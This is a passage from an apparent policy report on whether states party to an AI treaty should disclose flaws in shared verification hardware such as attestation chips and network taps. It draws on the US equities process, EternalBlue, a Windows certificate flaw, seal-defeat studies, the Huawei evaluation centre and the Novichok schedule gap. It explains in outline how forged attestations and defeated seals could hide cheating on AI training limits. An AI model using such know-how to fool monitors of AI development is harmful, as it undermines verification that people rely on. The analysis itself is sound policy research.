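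| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that found the flaw, which also recommends disclosure or retention | As soon as is practicable |
| Notice | The secretariat tells the other agencies | 1 business day after it acknowledges the submission |
| Claims | Agencies with a stake agree or disagree with the recommendation | 5 business days |
| Talks | The finding agency meets those that disagree | 7 business days |
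| Decision | The Equities Review Board | Monthly meetings, or sooner if urgent |
| Appeal | Any agency with a stake | 5 business days to give notice, with no limit on the outcome |
| Release | The finding agency tells the vendor | 7 business days where possible |

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the CIA, the budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA has a seat as part of the Defense Department and runs the secretariat, which must remain neutral. Gaudion, a law professor writing in about 2021, wanted to move the secretariat to a civilian agency because companies suspect the NSA of preferring to keep flaws secret. Experts interviewed for Polley's doctoral study, *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question* (2022), thought the NSA should keep the job. They worried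 more that intelligence agencies made up most of the board and that this might be influencing its decisions.

The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. It can also choose a course between disclosure and silence. Agencies might circulate protective advice without describing the flaw, limit how the government uses it, tell allies in confidence, or alert the vendor indirectly. If the board decides to retain a flaw, it must review it every year. An agency that discovers someone else exploiting a retained flaw must report this immediately, and discussion must begin again by the next business day.

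A disputed flaw may take 13 business days to reach the board and then wait weeks for a meeting. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. If the board voted to disclose, the vendor isn't told until the appeal ends, so appealing prolongs the secrecy. The loosest deadline is the first one, for submitting the flaw. The agency that found the flaw decides when it meets the threshold and when submission is practicable, and other agencies can't object to a delay over a flaw they don't know about.

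### What the board weighs and what never reaches it

An annex to the charter lists what the board should consider. On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much they rely on it, how severe the flaw is, and how likely an adversary is to find it. It also considers whether users would install a repair, since attackers can study the repair to learn how the flaw works and then attack users who have not installed it. On the offensive side, the board considers the flaw's value for intelligence, military or police work, whether other means would achieve the same result, and whether disclosure would expose sources or methods.

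Commercial and international interests get one question each. The international question is what would happen to US foreign relations if others learned that the government knew of the flaw. It covers the damage from being found out but not the harm to people abroad from leaving the flaw unreported. An agency confident of keeping the secret could rate that damage as close to zero. Polley recommends expanding this part of the annex and defining what counts as an overriding interest.

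Some flaws never reach the board for a decision. The charter allows exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with partners, and a classified annex gives the details. An agency reports an excepted flaw directly to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excepted. According to Zero Day, the exceptions cover flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws received from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Gaudion cites an estimate that the NSA budgeted 25.1 million dollars for buying flaws in 2013, and she fears that the exception for purchases under non-disclosure agreements could become so broad that the normal review rarely applies.

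The exception for foreign partners is a serious problem for a treaty. Suppose an ally of State A finds a way to forge attestations and shares it on condition that A tells nobody. Under rules like these, A could keep the flaw out of its own review, and if the treaty required A to report it, A would have to break either the treaty or its promise to the ally. The charter also requires any agency that finds a flaw in cryptography certified or approved by the NSA to tell the NSA, which then takes responsibility for the flaw and submits it for review. If the NSA had approved the cryptography in a treaty device, a single intelligence agency would control the first step in handling flaws in the device's most important parts.

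### How much outsiders can check

The charter is only a policy, and Polley found that nobody can compel an agency to comply with it because no executive order or equivalent presidential directive backs it. Congress has legislated only on reporting. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a classified report each year, with an unclassified appendix that the Director must make public (FindLaw, *Reports on intelligence community participation in Vulnerabilities Equities Process of Federal Government*).

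The duty to publish an unclassified appendix goes back to 2018, but only one is known to have appeared. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 flaws disclosed to vendors or the public in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 had come up in earlier years. The law also requires the number that vendors later fixed, but the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

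The count is of little use for estimating how often the government keeps a flaw, because the appendix omits how many flaws it reviewed and how many it retained. Officials have claimed that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws that go through review. At a rate of 90 per cent, the board would have kept about three flaws that year in addition to the 29 new ones it disclosed, while at 50 per cent it would have kept 29. Neither calculation includes the excepted flaws. According to Zero Day, the board had earlier voted to keep the ten older flaws, so about a quarter of that year's disclosures were of flaws the government had kept secret for at least a year.

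Estimates of how many flaws governments hold are also uncertain. In 2016, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, asked an audience of hackers how many they thought the NSA held. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reports that most guessed hundreds and nobody chose dozens. Healey thought dozens was closer to the truth. He pieced this estimate together from interviews, budgets and public documents, which shows how little direct evidence exists even for the most open of these systems.

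No successor to the 2017 charter had become public by early October 2026. The reporting law, as published on govinfo, would also apply to a successor document. In *After the Flood* (21 September 2026), Healey and Daniel called for changes to the process because they expect AI to uncover a great many new flaws.

The government has also opened a separate route for such flaws. A June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and other agencies. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, began work in July. Participation is voluntary, and the goal is to get flaws repaired. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* notes that the announcement does not specify how long findings would stay among the participants. Security experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces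 deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubt that Gold Eagle has enough analysts, and one warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. The equities charter exempts researchers' findings that are meant for rapid disclosure, which may cover much of what the clearinghouse receives. It is unclear whether an agency could ask to hold back a flaw reported to the clearinghouse.

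### Two Windows flaws

The best-known flaw that a government kept secret is the one behind EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for the file-sharing software in Microsoft Windows. EternalBlue let an attacker run code on a remote computer without any action by the user. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. The WannaCry attack in May and the NotPetya attack in June used it against unpatched computers and cost billions of dollars.

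Gaudion writes that the government followed the equities process in deciding to keep this flaw. However, if the officials' dates are right, the NSA already had the exploit when, by Daniel's account, it was reviewing flaws by itself. The original decision may therefore be better evidence of how an agency judges its own case than of how the full board decides. The annual reviews that should have followed did not lead to disclosure until after the theft.

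In January 2020 the NSA took the opposite course with CVE-2020-0601, a flaw in the way Windows checked digital certificates. It told Microsoft, which released a repair and publicly credited the agency. The affected certificates rely on elliptic curves, where a public key *Q* comes from a secret number *d* and an agreed starting point *G*:

*Q* = *dG*

Working out *d* from *Q* and *G* is not feasible. But Windows checked that a certificate contained a trusted *Q* without checking that it used the agreed *G*. An attacker could therefore choose a different secret, *d*′, and calculate a false starting point, *G*′ = (*d*′)⁻¹*Q*. Then *d*′*G*′ = *Q*, so the attacker had a working secret for a key that Windows trusted and could sign malicious software in a trusted company's name. A program that checked attestations and made the same mistake would accept forged statements about AI training. The Windows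 flaw that the NSA reported is therefore more similar to a cheating flaw than the other Windows flaw is.

Several differences could explain the two decisions. EternalBlue gave direct access to foreign computers, which is what an intelligence service wants most, while the certificate flaw only helped an attacker who could also intercept traffic or get a victim to open a file. The certificate flaw also undermined a check that US agencies themselves relied on, and by 2020 the NSA needed to repair its reputation. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* records that commentators praised the disclosure as a cultural shift from attack to defence, though its author was not convinced.

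Two cases cannot show such a shift, let alone how often the NSA discloses flaws. The public knows about EternalBlue because it was stolen, and about the certificate flaw because the NSA wanted credit for reporting it. Comparing the two leaves out flaws that the agency has kept secret or reported without publicity. Outsiders also cannot find out whether the agency still had a use for a flaw when it reported it.

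### Britain and China

In November 2018 Britain published its own equities process, which is run by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Technical experts from GCHQ's intelligence side and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, consider each flaw first, and disputed cases move up to more senior boards. The head of the Centre chairs the committee that oversees the process. GCHQ presumes that disclosure is in the national interest, then considers whether anyone could repair the flaw, how much intelligence depends on it and how dangerous it would be to keep it secret. It reviews the flaws it has kept secret at least once a year.

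Britain gives a defensive official more authority than the US charter does, but GCHQ, an intelligence agency, runs the process. Other departments join the Equity Board only as needed, though exceptional cases can go to the Foreign Secretary. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process from outside. GCHQ does not publish regular counts of the flaws it keeps secret.

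China's rules, in force since September 2021, apply to companies rather than intelligence agencies. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, usually before a fix exists. Independent researchers are only encouraged to report to the ministry, but they may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the vendor. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the government as well.

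There is dispute over whether such reports help Chinese hackers. The rules require the ministry to pass the reports to a centre under the police ministry and to the national computer emergency team. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso used public documents to trace where the reports go next, and found that the emergency team's partners included the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft judged that a rise in attacks by China-based groups using previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first year of the rules. The Chinese government says the rules are meant to get flaws repaired quickly and to stop people from publishing them too early.

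There is good evidence that companies' compulsory flaw reports can reach the intelligence service, but only circumstantial evidence that the service has used them. Nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw from a compulsory report to a state attack, and the rise that Microsoft saw could also have come from better hackers or better detection. Even so, a rival may distrust the arrangement simply because the reports can reach the service.

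Both systems could obstruct a treaty. The US process lets an agency that finds a flaw argue for keeping it secret, while the Chinese rules require companies to report flaws to the government and restrict what researchers can tell foreigners. A Chinese laboratory that found a flaw in a jointly built security processor might break domestic law by reporting it to a treaty body based abroad. A vendor in China might have to tell its government about a flaw within two days of learning of it, even if the treaty set an embargo.

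### When one side examines the other's equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in England is the closest documented precedent for a state-supervised laboratory that looks for flaws in a rival's equipment. It opened in 2010 because British telephone networks were using equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that British officials did not fully trust. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff held British security clearances. From 2014, a board led by a senior GCHQ official checked that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

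The centre reported its findings to the British network operators so that they could manage the risk, and Huawei was expected to make repairs. In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred flaws and other problems. In 2019, the board complained that Huawei had made no material progress on the concerns the board had already raised. It also reported that the British authorities attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

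This arrangement made it harder for GCHQ to keep flaws secret, because Huawei employed the people who found them and operators expected to hear from those people. The danger remained, however, because GCHQ supervised the examination, also had a use for flaws in foreign equipment, and has an equities process that allows it to retain them. Huawei accepted having to trust GCHQ in exchange for access to the British market, but a state that opened its own AI data centres to a rival's experts would want stronger guarantees.

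### The case for keeping a flaw

Governments have serious reasons to keep flaws secret. The charter defends this on the grounds that intelligence gathered through a flaw is sometimes the only way to understand a much larger threat, including break-ins already under way. If an agency learned of a flaw by watching another country's hackers, a sudden repair might also alert them that someone was watching. And because other flaws will remain after any repair, disclosure may improve security only slightly, despite a certain loss of intelligence.

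Some of this applies to AI agreements. National intelligence is one of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, and the agencies that supply it rely partly on flaws in ordinary software. If State B had to report every flaw it knew of, it might lose the means to discover a secret data centre in State A. A duty to report might avoid this by covering only the components used to verify the treaty, not office software or telephones. But that boundary would be hard to draw, because the verification tools likely to be ready first use commercial chips and standard cryptography, which intelligence services also attack elsewhere.

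The argument is much weaker for the verification devices themselves. The charter is based on the assumption that a government can weigh the risk to its own users against the value of attacking foreign ones. With a treaty device, the government has also agreed to protect foreign users' confidence. If A keeps secret a flaw in the chips that B relies on, A gains intelligence by undermining the assurance it promised B.

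### What would have to change for a treaty

An equities process can still improve a state's decision. It forces the agency that wants to exploit a flaw to hear from those the flaw would harm, and it brings retained flaws back for review. Officials who represent domestic users may raise the government's estimate of *R*, the net benefit of reporting in the previous section's model. Nobody on the board represents the rival or third countries that rely on the agreement. The State Department could argue that silence endangers a treaty, but under the annex's international question this argument matters mainly if the silence might be discovered.

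Secrecy also prevents a rival from checking how well the process works. The US charter requires the secretariat to keep records so that officials can review the process, but the rival never sees them. Even Congress's public appendix does not show how many flaws the government kept secret. If A told B that it discloses nine flaws out of ten, B could not check the claim or learn whether the tenth affected a treaty chip.

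More governments could adopt equities processes, as a Council on Foreign Relations task force recommended, according to OODA Loop. Polley also wants the United States to help other countries design them. This might build shared habits among allies. But A and B would each have a classified committee judging its own country's case, and both committees could decide in good faith to keep the same flaw secret. To prevent that, A and B would have to agree in advance to disclose flaws in treaty components, rather than leave the choice to their national boards.

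## What states and inspectors did with flaws in earlier arms control

Arms inspectors depended on imperfect equipment long before anyone proposed to monitor AI chips. Some of it was very simple, such as the tamper-indicating seal, which an inspector fixes to a container, door or camera housing and examines on the next visit. Unlike a lock, a seal only has to show that somebody got in. An intruder defeats it by opening and resealing it, or by fitting a copy, without the inspector noticing. Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, also count the tamper-evident cases around monitoring instruments as seals. By that definition, the casing of a network tap in State A's data centre would be a seal.

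### How quickly seals failed

Much of the public evidence on seals comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team, which worked at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and later at Argonne National Laboratory. The team tried to defeat security devices and then suggested improvements. In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, team member Johnston (2001) judged that most seals of the time were highly vulnerable to simple, rapid attacks and that manufacturers seemed to have designed few of them with disarmament in mind.

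Johnston (2006) gave results for 244 seal designs, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. Over half had critical uses, and about 19 per cent (roughly 46) played a part in nuclear safeguards, the checks on whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

| | Median | Mean |
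|---|---|---|
| Time the attacker spends at the container | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |

Johnston presents these as results for all 244 designs, though he does not say outright that every design failed. The times in the first row do not account for preparation or the difficulty of reaching the container unobserved. The figures also come from the attackers themselves, who were practised specialists, but their median time of 12 minutes to work out an attack suggests that many of the seals were not hard for them to defeat.

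A seal's price had little to do with how long it took to defeat. Across 393 attacks, the correlation between the two was only 0.10, so price accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in defeat time. The correlation for a seal's level of technology was slightly higher, at 0.19, so technology accounted for just under 4 per cent. These numbers do not carry over to AI hardware, because a security processor has little in common with a metal tag, but they are a reason not to assume that sophisticated equipment must be hard to fool.

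Johnston reported that simple countermeasures usually exist, but to use them inspectors need to understand a seal's weaknesses, look for the likely attacks and have seen examples. Secrecy about a seal's flaws therefore hampers inspection, because an inspector who has never heard of a flaw will not look for signs that someone has exploited it. The team also designed more than 20 seals on a different principle. An ordinary seal has to store evidence of tampering until somebody inspects it, which gives the intruder time to remove that evidence. The new seals start out holding information that shows nobody has tampered with them and erase it at the first disturbance, so the intruder has nothing left to hide or copy.

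### Who heard about the results

Johnston writes in *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisation that pays for an assessment often owns the findings, but that the assessors are still responsible for warning society of a clear danger. The Los Alamos team often could not tell whom else to warn, or in how much detail, even after consulting government rules on classified and sensitive information. Manufacturers sell many physical devices through layers of dealers, so nobody may have a full list of users. A repair can also take a long time to develop and install.

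Users who did hear of a flaw were often reluctant to act. Johnston writes that organisations tend to treat a new countermeasure as an admission that their security managers were negligent, so the managers understandably resist it. A state would similarly be admitting that its past inspections may have missed something.

In September 2006 Johnston presented his statistics in Moscow to a joint US–Russian working group on tamper-indicating devices. The statistics showed how weak seals were in general, but he did not link any result to a particular seal. This was consistent with his advice on writing up an assessment. He said a sponsor that wants public credit can release a harmless statistical summary, while the full report, with samples and demonstrations of the attacks, should go to the highest appropriate level without editing by middle managers.

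A summary of this kind lets a rival decide how far to trust seals without showing it how to open one, but it may achieve little. Johnston observes that vague warnings rarely lead to countermeasures, because managers usually want to see an attack described or demonstrated in detail before they believe it is possible. States A and B would face the same problem with a flaw in a treaty chip, since a warning general enough to be safe might be easy to ignore.

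After the team's work had moved to Argonne, Johnston and Warner, who had by then studied many hundreds of seals, concluded that many seal programmes, nuclear and non-nuclear, were largely "security theater", which gives an appearance of protection without stopping a determined adversary. They explain that governments might accept weak measures because these can reassure the public, give leaders something to show at a signing ceremony, and get inspectors into facilities, where informal observation may be worth more than the seals. A state with no wish to cheat or spy may therefore keep quiet about a flaw because it values the agreement and fears that disclosure would damage it.

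In the same paper, Johnston and Warner are even more pessimistic about information barriers, which are devices that take a secret measurement of a warhead or nuclear material and show inspectors only an unclassified result. The secured computers that would compare tap data with a declared training run have a similar purpose. Johnston and Warner say a barrier must work reliably, leak no secrets, and produce a result that inspectors can believe even if the inspected state builds and operates the device. They expect engineers to meet the first two requirements but suspect that the third may be impossible.

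They support this with a checklist of 25 warning signs of security theatre, such as great urgency to deploy a device or a refusal to let sceptics examine it. They think information barriers have shown, or are likely to show, 17 of the signs. Typical nuclear seal programmes often show 16, and the rule that two people must be present for sensitive nuclear work shows 6. The people who wrote the checklist also did the scoring, so the result reflects experts' suspicion of information barriers, which had not yet been used under any treaty. In the running example, jointly vetting the design would answer part of their objection, but A would still operate the device in its own building.

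### An index for deciding whom to tell

Johnston's paper on disclosure turns this experience into a scoring method, the Vulnerability Disclosure Index. The user rates a flaw on 18 factors and expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum 2,800 points. A higher percentage favours wider and more detailed disclosure. Some factors look odd at first, such as the one that gives a flaw more points in a badly protected building than in a well protected one. The reason is that attackers already have other ways into the badly protected building, and publicity may force its owners to improve security.

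If State B's engineers find a flaw in the shared network tap that would allow cheating, Johnston's "good guys" are the treaty body and the two states' verification staff, and the "bad guys" are any officials who want to cheat. The scores in the last column are plausible, but another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

| Factor | Most points when | Maximum | Tap flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
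| A. Risk | An attack would probably fail and do little harm | 300 | 25 |
| B. Obviousness | Almost anyone could spot the flaw | 200 | 50 |
| C. Time, cost and people needed | An attack needs a great deal of each | 100 | 75 |
| D. Skill and technology needed | Only experts could manage an attack | 100 | 75 |
| E. Countermeasures | They are cheap and simple | 200 | 50 |
| F. Present use against use in three years | Most devices are not yet in place | 100 | 50 |
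| G. Organisations affected | There are more than 200, or none yet | 200 | 20 |
| H. Security staff | The force is so large that leaks are likely | 100 | 25 |
| I. Defenders against attackers | Defenders far outnumber attackers | 200 | 100 |
| J. Identity of attackers | Nobody knows who they are | 100 | 25 |
| K. Reliance on secrecy | Security depends entirely on it | 100 | 25 |
| L. Other security measures | They are very poor | 120 | 30 |
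| M. Defenders' understanding | They have none | 300 | 75 |
| N. Faith in the technology | People think it invincible | 200 | 100 |
| O. Exaggerated claims | Promoters oversell it completely | 120 | 30 |
| P. Attackers' gain | They gain nothing | 120 | 0 |
| Q. Penalties for attackers | Penalties are very heavy | 80 | 60 |
| R. Finder's motives | The finder is entirely altruistic | 160 | 80 |
| **Total** | | **2,800** | **895** |

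The flaw loses most of its points because the stakes are so high and because only two states and a treaty body use the device. Its total of 895 gives a score of 32 per cent. Johnston recommends these levels of disclosure:

| Score | Audience | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | The public | Enough to reproduce the attack |
| 68–75% | The public | Partial |
| 60–67% | The public | Nothing of practical use to an attacker |
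| 50–59% | Security professionals, through trade journals and meetings | Enough to reproduce the attack |
| 40–49% | The same | Partial |
| 34–39% | The same | Nothing of practical use to an attacker |
| 12–33% | The affected defenders only, in private | As needed |
| Below 12% | Nobody | None |

A score of 32 per cent means B should privately warn those who rely on the tap. The closest of Johnston's own five examples is a hypothetical flaw in the protection of a university's goat mascot, which scores 29 per cent because it too concerns very few people. The example at the other end is a real weakness in civilian satellite-navigation receivers, which huge numbers of people use without knowing about the problem. It scores 69 per cent, which supports the Los Alamos team's earlier decision to make some of the details public.

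The exact score deserves little weight. If people trusted the taps slightly more and promoters exaggerated a little more, factors N and O might rise to 150 and 60. The score would then be 35 per cent, high enough to support publishing an outline in a trade journal. Johnston warns against treating such numbers as precise, calls his cut-off points somewhat arbitrary, and does not claim that five examples validate the method.

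The index gives little support to a government that wants to keep this flaw secret, and this result is more robust. An assessor would have to bring the total below 336 points to justify telling nobody, but setting the six highest entries in the tap column to zero would still leave 390, or 14 per cent.

The recommendation to warn the defenders is still hard to follow. Johnston assumes that the context usually shows who the defenders and attackers are, although he accepts that defenders are rarely entirely good. In the example, A is a defender because it relies on the tap to check B, but it is also the government most likely to exploit the flaw against B. Under factor J, the finder should try to keep the information from well-known attackers. B cannot warn everyone who uses the tap without also telling A. It could tell only the treaty body, but officials from A presumably work there.

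The timing of the discovery also affects the score. If B's engineers found the same flaw before anyone installed the taps, factor F would rise to 100 and factor G to 200. Repairs would also be cheaper, which might raise factor E to 100. The total would be 1,175, or 42 per cent, so B could discuss the flaw in some detail with a wider circle of specialists.

### How the IAEA has its equipment tested

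The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear safeguards inspections, has learned the value of finding flaws early. It does not deploy a seal or instrument until it has passed a vulnerability assessment. Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010) explain in *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* that if the assessment comes only at the end of development, member states have already invested heavily in the device and Agency staff have spent a lot of time on it. A bad result can then cause long delays and extra costs, or end the project, so everyone involved has a reason to hope that the assessors find nothing.

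Brockman and colleagues favour an approach that the General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested in 1998. A public-sector assessment team joins the designers as early as possible and looks for inherent weaknesses while they are still easy to change. The partners used this process to develop the VOID-3, an improved adhesive label seal for the Agency. Adhesive labels are a difficult kind of device to improve, and Johnston and Warner regard relying on them as roughly equivalent to having no tamper detection.

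Early assessment costs more and delays deployment, as Brockman and colleagues acknowledge. It may also weaken the assessors' independence, because after months of work on a design they are partly judging their own advice. When rivals share the device, an assessor from State A who joins early also learns the design in depth and has more chances to plant a flaw, or to notice one and say nothing. The parties might therefore want a second team that had no part in the design to test the finished device.

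The IAEA depends on its member states for money and expertise. Johnston's team, for instance, worked in US government laboratories. It is unclear who may see what such assessors find. If Johnston's general observation about sponsors applies, the findings belong to whoever commissioned the work, which could be the Agency or a member state that paid for the device. A national laboratory also answers to its own government, which might learn of a flaw before the Agency does and put it through an equities process like the American one. This is a structural conflict of interest, but it does not show that any laboratory has withheld a finding.

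The conflict is worse if the Agency uses the same equipment to inspect the assessor's own country. The United States is only mildly tempted, because it openly possesses nuclear weapons and would gain little by deceiving inspectors about its civilian material. States A and B would have a far more serious conflict, because they would probably supply most of the experts able to test a network tap and each would be the other's main suspect. Johnston wants assessors to declare any conflict of interest in their reports, but everybody would already know about this one. Joint testing by both states may be a better safeguard.

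American and Russian specialists have shared ways of looking for flaws and general warnings about weak equipment. It is much harder for a state to report a specific flaw in treaty equipment it shares with a rival. Johnston and his co-authors record no case of this, and there is no well-known example elsewhere in arms control. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that states have stayed silent, since such a report would probably have gone through confidential channels.

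### Novichok, a gap that governments knew about

There is better evidence of governments keeping quiet about a gap in a treaty's coverage. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of any chemical to kill or injure people through its toxicity. Its routine checks are narrower and depend on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. States must declare certain work with the listed chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the declared sites. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. Using an unlisted nerve agent as a weapon is still illegal, but the routine checks largely don't cover it.

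The Soviet Union secretly developed such a group of agents, the Novichoks, during the Cold War. According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to have negotiators include them. Schedule 1 therefore left them out when the convention opened for signature in 1993.

Those governments kept silent for two reasons. They did not want to reveal how they had learned of the agents, and they feared that publicity would help others make them. The second reason is serious because a schedule has to identify the chemicals it covers. Listing the agents would have told every member of the convention (now 193 states), and anyone else who read the schedule, that a new class of weapon existed and roughly what it was. A software company can repair a flaw before announcing it, but no repair would have stopped a hostile government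 or terrorist group from trying to copy a Novichok. Russia presumably knew about the agents already, so the silence mainly kept the information from others.

This benefit shrank as information leaked. McLeish traces the public reports back to newspaper articles from 1991 and 1992 in *The Skripal case*. In 1997, while the United States was debating whether to ratify the convention, the *Washington Times* claimed to quote a classified Pentagon publication on Russian chemical weapons. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, later described the agents in a memoir. Costanzi and Koblentz date the first public account of the agents' structure to this book, in 2009, but the schedules stayed the same for another decade.

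In March 2018 somebody in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. They survived, but in July Dawn Sturgess died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denies involvement. According to paNOW, Anthony Hughes, a former UK Supreme Court judge who led an inquiry into Sturgess's death, later concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack on Skripal.

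The poisonings showed how little information the OPCW had about Novichok agents. Kelle, an OPCW policy officer at the time, writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the organisation's scientific advisers had considered the agents in 2011 but had no information that could confirm what was being said about them. In May 2018 the Director-General asked member states for help, and the advisers looked again. They still found no verifiable data on the agents' toxicity, medical treatment, or methods of protection and detection. Only Russia publicly acknowledged answering the request, though other governments may have replied in private. Russia sent scientific papers and patents that its officials had used to suggest that Western countries might have invented the agents.

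Eight days after the attack on Skripal, Britain's prime minister told Parliament that a government laboratory had identified the agent as a Novichok, and that Britain knew Russia had produced it before. So at least one government could recognise the weapon within days, while the treaty body's advisers had nothing they could verify. If B quietly stopped relying on A's attestations, it would leave third countries as uninformed as those advisers were.

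Member states adopted the amendment about 20 months after the first poisoning. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia responded the next month with five proposals, one of which covered a different class of agents that the US military had once studied. The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian package in February, mainly because one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, which sent it to the full conference of member states. After Russia dropped the disputed part, the conference approved both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. A state that reports a gap in an AI agreement should likewise expect its rival to respond by listing other gaps.

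The long delay may also have deprived inspectors of some evidence. Under the amended schedules, states need not declare facilities they have already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, Russia announced it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok work began. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new rules.

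Listing the agents earlier would probably not have prevented the poisonings by itself. A government prepared to use a banned weapon would hardly have hesitated to leave it out of a declaration, and Britain accused Russia of failing for years to declare its past programmes. But a listing in the 1990s would have given the OPCW a clear reason to collect data on the agents and prepare its inspectors to detect them. Scientists published much more work on detection and decontamination after 2018, once the agents' existence was no longer in doubt.

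The OPCW's advisers urged states to share what they knew in ways that limited the risk of proliferation. The joint proposal also limited that risk, perhaps by accident. It defined the two families so broadly that they included a vast number of possible chemicals, and its examples had not appeared in earlier public writing about Novichoks. A reader could not easily tell from the list which members of the families made effective weapons. Despite their breadth, the new entries missed some relatives of the listed agents. In August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar nerve agent that was not on any schedule.

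## Writing a duty to report: who must tell whom, what and how fast

Western governments broke no rule when they kept quiet about the Novichoks. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members propose changes to its schedules, but it does not oblige them to point out chemicals that are missing. A state that finds a flaw in shared verification technology would be in a similar legal position today, so the parties to an AI agreement will have to write a duty to report into it if they want one.

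### What binds states now

The closest existing rule is norm J, one of 11 norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace that a United Nations group of government experts agreed on in 2015. Under it, states should encourage responsible reporting of flaws in information technology and share what they know about remedies. ICT4Peace (2026) describes the norms as voluntary. Norm J is also worded so weakly that a state could honour it by setting up a hotline for researchers while its own intelligence service kept secret every flaw it found.

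The norm has not become stronger since. In 2025 a UN working group agreed to set up a permanent forum on these subjects, the Global Mechanism. During the final round of talks, some states wanted to add norm J to a list of practical confidence-building measures. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that the idea lacked broad support and that negotiators dropped or deferred it. At the Mechanism's first full session in July 2026, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements on information security (namib.online, *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*, 2026). But the Mechanism is a subsidiary body of the General Assembly (Digital Watch, *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*), so it can only issue recommendations, and making norm J binding would take a treaty.

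The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, so State B might argue that State A acts in bad faith if it says nothing about a broken chip. The International Court of Justice limited such arguments in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, holding that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. B would therefore have to find a promise in the treaty that A's silence undermines, such as a promise to support the verification system. It could then argue that A isn't honestly supporting the system if it knows the system doesn't work and says nothing. The argument is reasonable, but a court might reject it, and the dispute might never reach a court.

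B's lawyers would probably also cite the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and was responsible because it had warned nobody. However, the Court relied on the danger to life and on Albania's control of its own waters, while an undisclosed flaw in a chip design lies in nobody's territory and harms no one until somebody uses it. The comparison would be more convincing if A knew that a company inside its borders was already exploiting the flaw.

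Arms control treaties also protect national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, listening stations and other tools for watching its rivals from a distance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means and from using deliberate concealment to impede them. Several later treaties contain similar wording. Both bans apply to actions, so a state that merely knows of a flaw violates neither. A network tap that both states vetted and installed is also unlikely to count as one state's national technical means.

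Nuclear safeguards come closer to imposing a duty to report flaws. Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, a state must send a special report "without delay" if the containment around nuclear material has unexpectedly changed in a way that would let someone remove it without authorisation. The state must report even if nothing is missing. But the duty covers changes at the state's own plants, such as a damaged wall. It would not obviously apply if the state learned that a type of seal had always been easy to open.

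Merely knowing about a flaw therefore almost certainly breaches none of these rules. The state would be in breach if it used the flaw to break a limit in the agreement, or lied when answering a question the agreement required it to answer.

### What one draft AI treaty requires

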